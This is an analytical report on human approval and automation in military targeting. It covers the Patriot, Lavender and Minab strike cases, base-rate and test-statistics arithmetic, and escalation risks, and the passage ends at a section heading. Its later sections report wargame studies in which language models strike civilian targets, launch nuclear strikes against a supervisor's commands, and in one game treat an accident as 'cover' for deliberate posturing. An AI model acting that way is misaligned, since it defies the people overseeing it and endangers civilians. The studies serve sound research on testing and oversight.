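A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that there were roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, if the software detected every enemy missile and mistook just one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, half of its missile alarms would still be false. An operator who knows only that the software is nearly always right about aircraft would trust those alarms far too much.

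The crew that approved firing on the Tornado had almost no independent information, so their approval added little. But removing the approver would not have saved the aircraft, because the software had already classified it as a threat. A working radio link, narrower criteria for classifying threats, or a rule against firing at a lone anti-radiation missile might have saved it.

### Lavender in Gaza, from 2023

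In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, and described the role as little more than a stamp of approval.

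The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate before approving its wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list. Checking a target's sex catches only one kind of error, and misses a policeman whose phone use resembles a fighter's or a man who has the same name as a fighter.

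The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and army rules. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept.

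The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers. The army disputes it, and no outside body has examined the approval records. It measures how long an officer took to accept a name and excludes the later launch decision. If commanders did accept a 10% error rate in advance, as the officers said, longer reviews would have helped only if reviewers had been allowed to apply a stricter standard.

### The school in Minab, 2026

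On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

US target data listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 11 March, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart) and The Washington Post (2026) had both reported that outdated data might be the cause. According to a preliminary finding that the New York Times described and Futurism relayed, officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

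The school was a planned target, so people had years to find the mistake. US senator Kaine (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, but officials had kept revalidating it as a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, explains that the analyst's note was in a tool not linked to the target database, and repeated reviews never updated the entry.

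*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) uses interviews with former officials to describe the later checks. Reviewers normally look over such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison here. The newer images showed additional walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school, but a reviewer who looked only at the old file would have had little reason to doubt it.

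Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of them attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Common Dreams, citing an earlier CNN report, adds that officials had been told the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

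Central Command received the investigator's report in April but was still holding it in July, and the DIA had not yet done the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

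### What is known about AI's part in Minab

US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that US forces carried out the strike, and according to all the reports, outdated data contributed to it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that during the campaign, US forces relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and, according to The Decoder, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

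Nobody has publicly established whether Maven or Claude recommended the school, moved it up the list or summarised its file. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were asking whether AI models or other software were to blame, while officials called the bombing human error either way. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and say that AI is mostly used to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones already on a list. O'Connor's summary of later media reports includes over-reliance on AI among the causes.

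These accounts could be reconciled if AI passed on an old human error and the approvers assumed that a modern system would have caught it. That would be automation bias, but no published finding shows that it happened. There is also no evidence that a machine made the launch decision, and CNN's sources say senior commanders approved the strikes.

Lawfare lists earlier mistakes of this kind by US forces, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten misidentified civilians. Minab is therefore stronger evidence that several layers of human approval can fail together than that AI caused the failure. The reviews all relied on the same database entry, so each new approval increased confidence but provided no new information.

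### How much a check is worth

Suppose software recommends 2,000 strikes and 5% of them are wrong. If no one checks the recommendations, forces launch 100 mistaken strikes. An approver who catches 60% of the errors reduces that to 40, and one who catches 10% reduces it to 90.

Approvers also refuse some of the 1,900 valid strikes. Each valid strike is assumed to bring a benefit of 1 and each bad one to do a harm of 9, the same ratio as in the earlier launch-rule example. The last column shows how much better or worse the result is than launching every strike.

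| Bad strikes caught | Valid strikes refused | Bad strikes launched | Valid strikes lost | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 40 | 38 | 502 |
| 60% | 10% | 40 | 190 | 350 |
| 10% | 2% | 90 | 38 | 52 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 190 | −100 |

The approver in the bottom row refuses good and bad strikes at the same rate, which is no better than refusing strikes at random. A check is valuable when the approver can tell good strikes from bad ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* likewise argues that tests of AI use in general must measure both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

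If better software gets only 1% of the 2,000 recommendations wrong, there are 20 bad strikes. An approver who catches 60% of them stops 12, which is worth as much as 108 valid strikes. Refusing 2% of the 1,980 valid strikes loses about 40, so the check is still worthwhile. Refusing 10% loses 198, so the check does more harm than good. As software improves, an approver has to refuse a smaller share of valid strikes to remain useful, while long runs of correct recommendations make it harder to stay alert.

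The calculation leaves out some important things. A refusal may only delay a strike until someone checks the target again, which is much less serious than losing the target. The figure of 9 for harm is arbitrary, and a strike on a full school is far worse than one on an empty lorry. The law also requires attackers to verify each target, so a commander can't excuse a careless strike by pointing to valid targets that a slower process would have lost.

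### Repair human approval, or stop relying on it

Some people conclude from this record that armed forces should give approvers better conditions. Others conclude that approval is a poor safeguard and that safety has to come instead from limits set before the mission or from software that decides better than people do.

The four cases give little support for simply removing the approver. Software that fired on the Patriot's classification would still have hit the Tornado, and software that relied on the Minab database would still have hit the school. Software that compared recent images or searched for the address might well have found the mistake at Minab, but a person could still have kept the launch decision. Only the Vincennes case suggests that a machine might have done better alone, and even there a clearer display of altitude might have prevented the mistake.

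Automation bias is only part of the problem. The Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, but the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data, and the commanders in the Minab case reportedly bypassed correct warnings. Training people to be more sceptical of machines might have helped the Patriot crew but made the other two errors worse.

The evidence supports several fixes more directly. Approvers could identify the target from raw images before they see the software's answer. A second reviewer could work from a different source, so that one old database entry cannot pass every check. Software could block approval of a target whose data are out of date until a named person has rechecked it, so that commanders would have to resolve a warning they can now ignore. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include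 features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

Armed forces would also have to find out whether the fixes work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a record of accept and reject decisions can't show whether the approver really checked the recommendations. In exercises, trainers could mix known errors into realistic recommendations and count how many errors each approver catches and how many valid targets each refuses. Lewis also wants militaries to assess the effects of real strikes, because otherwise they can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. Cohen reports that Central Command has restricted what investigators learned about Minab to a handful of officers, which makes such assessments harder.

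These repairs take minutes or hours, which planned strikes usually allow, even at the average pace of the Iran campaign's first four days. But training can't give a Patriot crew time to investigate a missile that will arrive in seconds. For such weapons, it makes more sense to rely mainly on narrow firing criteria, working identification equipment and a commander's decision about when to switch on automatic fire, and to keep a veto for the errors operators can spot in time.

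## How a machine's launch decision goes wrong and what testing can show

When a missile arrives too fast for anyone to check it, safety depends on the software and the limits people have set on it. The software can fail because its data are old or wrong, it mistakes one object for another, or its training didn't cover the conditions. An enemy can deceive it, its commander can give it the wrong goal, and one fault can affect every unit that runs the same program. Testing can measure some of these failures well but can hardly measure others.

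Different systems can fail in different ways. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another. For example, a drone that follows a truck marked by its pilot can't misread an order. A language model that plans strikes from written reports can, but it may never process a picture of the truck.

### Old or wrong data

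Suppose a launch system's map shows the building beside a truck-mounted launcher as a warehouse, although the building became a school two years ago. The rest of the system works correctly, so it identifies the launcher, calculates from the outdated map that a strike would harm nobody nearby, and fires.

The Minab strike began with this kind of error. Just Security notes that the school shares a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which are lawful targets, so a correct record would have had to distinguish the school from the buildings around it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg has since reported that the Maven system recommended the school site, but AI's role remains unresolved.

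An approver watching live video might notice children in the yard. Software is better at detecting old records because it can check every date without fatigue, but a date check won't catch wrong coordinates that someone entered yesterday.

### Mistaking one vehicle for another

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the valley in a week, and 20 of them are missile launchers. Recognition software flags 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 19 launchers and about 20 harmless vehicles. If the system fires at everything the software flags, about half of its strikes will target harmless vehicles.

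When real targets are rare, even a small error rate can produce as many false alarms as correct ones. The Patriot's operators faced the same base-rate problem. The software classifies about 98% of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would also get about 98% right.

The same software can look excellent or dangerous depending on where people use it:

| Setting | Launchers | Other vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
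|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| Road outside a launcher base | 200 | 800 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| The valley | 20 | 980 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| The valley, if a second sensor must agree | 20 | 980 | 18 | 0.4 | 98% |

A manufacturer could truthfully report that 98% of flags were correct in its test, even though only 49% would be correct when the buyer used the software in the valley. A launch threshold of 0.9 would not protect against this if the software's probabilities were based on the test.

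The last row assumes that the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and that its errors are independent of the first's. But both sensors might mistake a lorry carrying long pipes for a launcher. If the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's wrong flags, only about 65% of the remaining flags are correct.

An approver could see the pipes in a clear daylight picture and refuse, but may see no more in a grainy infrared image than the software detected. Showing approvers how many of the last 40 flags in this valley were wrong would help more than showing them the test score, which would only reassure them.

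Identifying individual people is harder still. Wood and colleagues describe the US company Clearview AI, which claims to hold 2 billion face images from Russian social media and has offered Ukraine its face recognition system, whose reliability they consider unclear. If one comparison in a million gave a false match, checking one face against 2 billion images would produce 2,000 false matches, so a match alone would be a poor reason to launch.

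### Conditions the training didn't cover

Recognition software usually generalises from examples instead of using rules such as "a launcher has eight wheels". *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) concludes that only statistical tests can establish how well such a system works, and that the test data must be complete and representative of the place where it will operate. Software trained on pictures of clean launchers in summer may do badly on launchers under snow or netting, and may still report high confidence.

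Language models have a related problem when information is missing. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real fighting since 1945 and scored their tactical decisions from 0 to 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.84. Deleting 40% of the sentences lowered its score to 0.74, and deleting 60% lowered it to 0.52. The models didn't reliably become more cautious or ask for more information. If the passages about terrain and nearby civilians were gone but the troop numbers remained, the models often just compared those numbers.

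An approver who knows that it snowed overnight has a reason to distrust the software that morning, but one who reads only the model's summary can't tell what information the model lacked. Engineers can make the system hold fire when an image differs too much from its training images, though this check will also be wrong sometimes.

### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can create the conditions in which the software fails. It can set out plywood launchers so that the attacker wastes missiles, disguise real launchers as lorries, or make a civilian lorry look like a launcher. Tests on randomly chosen vehicles reveal little about this danger, because the enemy may paint all its vehicles in a pattern that causes the software to misidentify them and that none of the test vehicles had.

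False reports can harm a model's performance more than missing ones. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48, a much larger drop than when they deleted the same share. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction.

An adversary might want the machine to kill civilians. In a June letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that such an incident could lead allies to restrict US access to bases or airspace, which gives adversaries a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems. A decoy parked beside a school in an allied country might be enough to cause such a strike.

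Human approvers fall for decoys too, but a suspicious one might ask why a launcher is standing in the open with no crew. People also tend to change their behaviour after hitting a couple of decoys, while software that nobody has updated will keep hitting them.

### A goal that leaves something out

Suppose a commander who wants to protect a city orders an AI agent to destroy as many launchers as possible before morning. The agent attacks six empty launchers in a repair yard and ignores a loaded one in a forest because finding it would take hours. It has followed the order exactly without making the city any safer.

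The goal can also change after the commander sets it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent's objectives may shift under operational pressure. For example, after several launchers escape, an agent that keeps a record of its work might start to favour speed over checking.

Approving each strike separately does little to prevent this. All six strikes in the repair yard hit real launchers and endangered nobody, so a careful approver would probably have allowed them all. Someone reviewing the whole list at midnight would be more likely to ask about the launcher in the forest.

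### The same fault in every unit

Suppose 100 drones each have a 1% chance of making a wrongful strike on a given night. If their errors are independent, the average is one wrongful strike a night, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If the errors instead come from a shared software fault that has a 1% chance of making all 100 drones err together, the average is still one, but on about one night in a hundred all 100 drones make wrongful strikes. A commander who looks only at the average can't tell these situations apart.

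Agents that each work properly can also go wrong as a group because, as Richard and colleagues point out, outputs that are valid separately may conflict. For example, two agents might each fire a missile at the same launcher, and the second missile might arrive when rescuers are already there.

If people approve each strike, one of them may notice the first few mistakes and warn the others. That is impossible if all 100 drones attack within a minute. A commander could send five, assess the results and then release the rest, but this would give the enemy time to react.

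### How language models chose targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30.

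Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power plant, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each model ran 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian targets, which appear to break the rule of distinction, and strikes on dual-use targets, which may be lawful but need a careful proportionality assessment. To measure moral risk, he gave each of these targets a fixed casualty estimate, averaged from three real attacks. The estimates ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, with 210 for a hospital. He recorded the average estimate per strike and the highest single-strike estimate in each simulation.

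| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average casualty estimate per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, it rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model mattered more than the region. However, the number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance.

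The models chose strikes on civilians far less often than random selection would have. Six countries each taking three actions per turn over 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation, and picking at random would produce about 42 strikes on civilians. But a commander would not accept even one deliberate attack on a hospital.

The design probably affected the results. Drinkall acknowledges that a list half full of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. An approver would immediately reject an action called "civilian hospital", and engineers could remove it from the list. In a real system, a hospital would more likely be mislabeled. The dual-use strikes are therefore more relevant to the launch decision, because each one requires a judgment about civilian harm that labeling targets or blocking actions can't replace.

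### Tests on newer models

Li and colleagues also measured legal compliance in tests run in January and February 2026. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and the researchers calculated how often each model's plans respected the applicable constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small models between 31.0% and 38.5%.

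Most violations happened because the model failed to notice that a legal constraint applied. Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Letting models reason before they answered raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and Claude's compliance rose to 94.5%. Some models refused certain scenarios, with GPT-5.4 Pro refusing 18.4%. In a launch system, a refusal would presumably mean holding fire, which would protect a school from a strike but could leave a city under attack.

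The small models' results matter for drones that lose their link, since these have to carry their own computers. On a gaming laptop, the small models took 27 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressed versions were faster but still missed a five-second limit in more than 85% of scenarios, and their compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

Three of the language models being tested also did the grading, so small differences between the best models mean little. In a check on 27 scenarios, the graders agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time.

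*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of the rules instead. It gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. One question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule, so a model can choose it without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

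GPT-4o scored 95.4% on these questions, yet it chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tasks are very different, but a high score on the rules doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

There is less evidence on whether models follow the rules under pressure. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, Claude's tactical score was 0.95 when the two sides were roughly equal and 0.76 when one side was more than three times as strong. The researchers think models increasingly ignore legal limits when a fight looks hopeless, but their scores for these fights measure tactics rather than legality. They also applied the five-second limit only to the small models. A score of 92% from a model with time to write a plan doesn't show that it would do as well in a system that has seconds to fire.

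### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has a fixed chance p of failing in each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. Even with a failure rate below one in 1,000, a force that launched 2,000 strikes could expect up to two failures.

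For 95% of the flags in the valley example to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless vehicles. To confirm a rate that low, testers would have to show the software around 3,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames of video from one car park may show only 40 vehicles, which makes them closer to 40 trials. The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, and showing an error rate below one in 1,000 for each would take about 180,000 trials. Simulation can supply that many trials, but a simulator that draws snow badly will give misleading results for snow. Random trials, however many are run, also can't show how the system will perform against an enemy who searches for a disguise that fools it.

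AI agents are harder to test than recognition software. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rely on assumptions that hold less well for agents, including that testers can describe the range of possible behaviour and that the system stays the same after the test. An agent with a memory changes as it works, so its test results can go out of date even if nobody updates the agent. Errors also build up over a series of steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99.5% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it succeeds only about 90% of the time.

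Richard and colleagues think testing can support narrow claims, provided the methods mature. For example, engineers might show that a lock prevents any weapon release outside a fixed area, which is much easier than showing that an agent makes good decisions. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date, and somebody to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

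Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three US processes. The law-of-war review covers whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Senior officials separately check autonomous weapons against Directive 3000.09, before development and again before fielding. Testing then establishes what the weapon can do.

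A weapon can pass the legal review and still be unlawful to use in a particular place. A radar-hunting drone could pass because forces can use it lawfully in a desert, even though using it over a town might be unlawful. Someone still has to judge whether the use is lawful before each launch or activation.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. Armed forces have good reasons to retrain recognition software on recent images, especially when the enemy changes its camouflage. But Wood and Hamilton note that even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. If a review takes 60 days and a new version arrives every 14, the fourth update will be ready before the first version has been cleared. Commanders must then choose between the reviewed version and newer ones that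 haven't passed review.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. This could catch problems while they are easy to fix. But the companies would decide how much to consult the advisers, so the advisers couldn't replace an outside reviewer who can refuse approval.

Another option is to approve a range of updates in advance. A new version could enter service without a full review if it passed the same tests as the old one and left the limits on area, target type and weapon release unchanged. The tests would need new images each time, because developers would otherwise gradually fit the software to the old ones.

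Reviewers also need to know what the weapon did in combat. A measure described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would write the existing review process into law and require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Those records would help investigators tell whether a mistaken strike came from an outdated map or a misrecognised truck, which need different fixes.

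### Where machines may do better, and how to find out

Machines already recognise some targets better than people can, but few civilian objects resemble those targets. A Harpy drone can identify a radar signal, and a Phalanx gun can work out an incoming missile's course, faster than any unaided person could.

The evidence is weaker for vehicles and people seen on camera. No public test shows that current software alone outperforms a rested analyst using the same software.

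The strongest argument for machine launch decisions is that a machine could make mistakes and still kill fewer civilians than people do. If it did, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. People bombed the school in Minab after years of reviews. Software can apply a rule about old data every time, and engineers who find a fault can correct it in every drone at once.

US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Success in verifying intelligence would show that machines notice things people miss, but not that they should launch strikes on their own.

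Armed forces could test the stronger claim with a shadow trial. The software would receive the same information as a human team and record whether it would launch or hold, but it couldn't fire. Investigators would later establish what each target really was, including the ones the team left alone. The human team should also have software to help it.

A shadow trial can only estimate deaths, so the final evidence would have to come from real strikes. Suppose 5% of strikes with human approval harm civilians and the machine's true rate is 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,500 comparable strikes of each kind. A large war produces enough strikes (the Iran campaign had 13,000 targets), but it would be harder to investigate what happened to civilians after each strike.

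A machine that lowers the rate of civilian harm per strike could still increase the total, because easier launches may lead to more strikes. If 5% of 1,000 strikes harm civilians, that is 50 strikes. If a machine halves the rate but the force launches 3,000 strikes, 75 of them harm civilians. Researchers should therefore compare total civilian deaths for the same military result.

Systems with a good record could still share a fault. A fault with a 1% chance of appearing each night has a 68% chance of never appearing in a 38-day campaign. Before relying on such a record, armed forces should plant faults during exercises and count how many simulated strikes go ahead before someone stops them.

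## Escalation between automated forces and the nuclear case

A mistaken launch can start a wider war if the other side answers it, and an automated opponent may answer within seconds. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, warn that volatile interactions between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles could cause unintended escalation, and that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine decide to start a war. With nuclear weapons, the same problem could kill millions, and it can arise even when a person formally makes the launch decision.

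### How a false launch spreads

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait at night with armed drone boats, and neither country wants a war. One of country A's boats mistakes a sudden turn by one of country B's boats for an attack and sinks it. B's command system traces the missile to its source and, under a rule that B's admirals approved months earlier, sinks A's boat. A's coastal battery detects the attack on A's boat and fires at a ship with a crew of 40 that controls B's drones. All this takes one minute, and only the first boat makes a mistake. The two defence ministers need at least 15 minutes to find out what happened and reach each other by phone.

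Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how many new strikes each strike sets off, on average, before people step in. Call that number m. If m is below 1, the expected total, counting the first strike, is

1 / (1 − m)

If m is 0.5, an exchange averages two strikes in total, and if m is 0.9, it averages ten. If m is 1 or more, the average is infinite, and the exchange may continue until people stop it or the weapons run out. With an m of 1.5, the tenth round of replies alone averages about 58 strikes. At 20 seconds a round, the tenth round comes after three minutes and 20 seconds, long before the ministers speak.

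Human approval lowers m, because an officer can decide not to respond, and it slows each round. A ship's gun that only shoots down incoming missiles adds almost nothing to m as long as it identifies them correctly, because its shots don't hit anything the enemy would avenge. A system that strikes back at the launcher does add to m, which is another reason to treat automatic counter-attack differently from automatic defence.

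Restraint is also harder to communicate to a machine. A captain who wants to avoid a fight can turn away, fire a warning shot or wait, and hope that the opposing captain understands. A drone that attacks anything matching a target type will attack a retreating ship too, unless its designers program it to hold fire on ships that turn away. But an enemy who learned that rule could use a retreat as cover.

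Finally, B can see where the missile came from but not why A's boat fired it. A may truthfully blame a software fault, but it would probably say the same after a deliberate attack meant to test B's response. Sharing the boat's software logs might settle the matter, but that would take hours and reveal how A's weapons work. Human crews also make mistakes that look deliberate, but automation adds an excuse that an aggressor could use and an innocent country would struggle to prove.

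### The comparison with market crashes

Something similar happened in finance in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped around a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). The programs reacted to one another's sales faster than people could work out what was happening, and produced a result that none of their owners wanted.

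Escalation between automated forces would be harder to stop than the flash crash, because no operator can halt both sides of a war and nobody can reverse the deaths from a strike. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once. During the flash crash, a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

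Each navy could build a halt into its own systems, but the one that halted first would be exposed if the other kept firing. The two could agree beforehand not to counter-attack automatically for, say, ten minutes after a first strike in the strait, while keeping their missile defences running. That would give the ministers most of the time they need. But each side would have to trust that the other had programmed the pause, which is hard to verify.

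### The risk over a 60-day crisis

Even a very reliable system can become a serious danger in a long crisis. Suppose each of two sides has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false launch on any given day. Over 60 days there are 120 chances for one to happen, so the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. Nobody could confirm such a low daily rate by watching the system at work. By the 3/n rule for clean test records, it would take about 30,000 days without a false launch, or 82 years.

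The calculation assumes that false launches are independent and that the daily rate never changes. It may understate the danger because each side's behaviour can raise the other's rate. When A puts its forces on alert, B's sensors pick up more suspicious activity, and B's commanders may lower the launch threshold or switch from requiring human approval to allowing only a human veto. If the daily chance of a false launch rises to 1 in 1,000 on each side for ten tense days, the risk over the whole crisis rises from 1.2% to about 3%. If errors merely tended to fall on the same days, with the average rate unchanged, the chance of at least one false launch would go down slightly.

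Assuming that the two sides' errors are independent also badly understates the chance that both launch. Under that assumption, the probability that each side makes a false launch at some point in the 60 days is about 1 in 28,000. But if a false launch by one side has a 20% chance of drawing an automatic strike from the other, the probability that both launch is about 1 in 420.

### Language models as national leaders

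Almost no real data exist on escalation between machines, so researchers have run simulations in which language models play national leaders. That role gives the models far more to decide than whether to launch a single strike.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which the same language model controlled all eight fictional countries. In each of 14 turns, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

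None of the models significantly de-escalated over the 14 turns. When the simulation began without an incident, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and it made about 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none in any of the three situations, but nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version justified one attack by noting that many countries have nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it."

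These models are now obsolete, and the researchers described their work as a proof of concept. But the problem persists in more capable models with better reasoning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. If a model may ignore an order to hold fire, a human veto has to be enforced by a lock on the weapon that the model cannot open.

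### Payne's nuclear-crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline and others were open-ended.

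Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached a given level or higher.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose one of the eight actions that involved conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. Threats tended to backfire. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

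The games simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of turning into an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen less extreme actions. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately. The models sometimes took advantage of the confusion. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing.

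GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it was restrained and lost every time to the other models. With a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use in every game and won 75% of them. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would probably have called it safe.

The strongest objection is that the rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and wins the game if its lead is large enough. A model can therefore win by launching a nuclear attack, and it does not have to answer to a population, worry about losing allies or depend on a general who might refuse the order. Payne also gave the models dramatic roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios told them that their opportunity might never come again. A real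 command would not allow most of these conditions.

The objection means the percentages are a poor forecast of what models would do in a real crisis, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game, which had the same scoring rules. Real leaders also face deadlines and rewards for looking tough, so it matters that such pressures can undo a model's restraint. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of the findings firmly.

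### A test in which models rarely chose nuclear use

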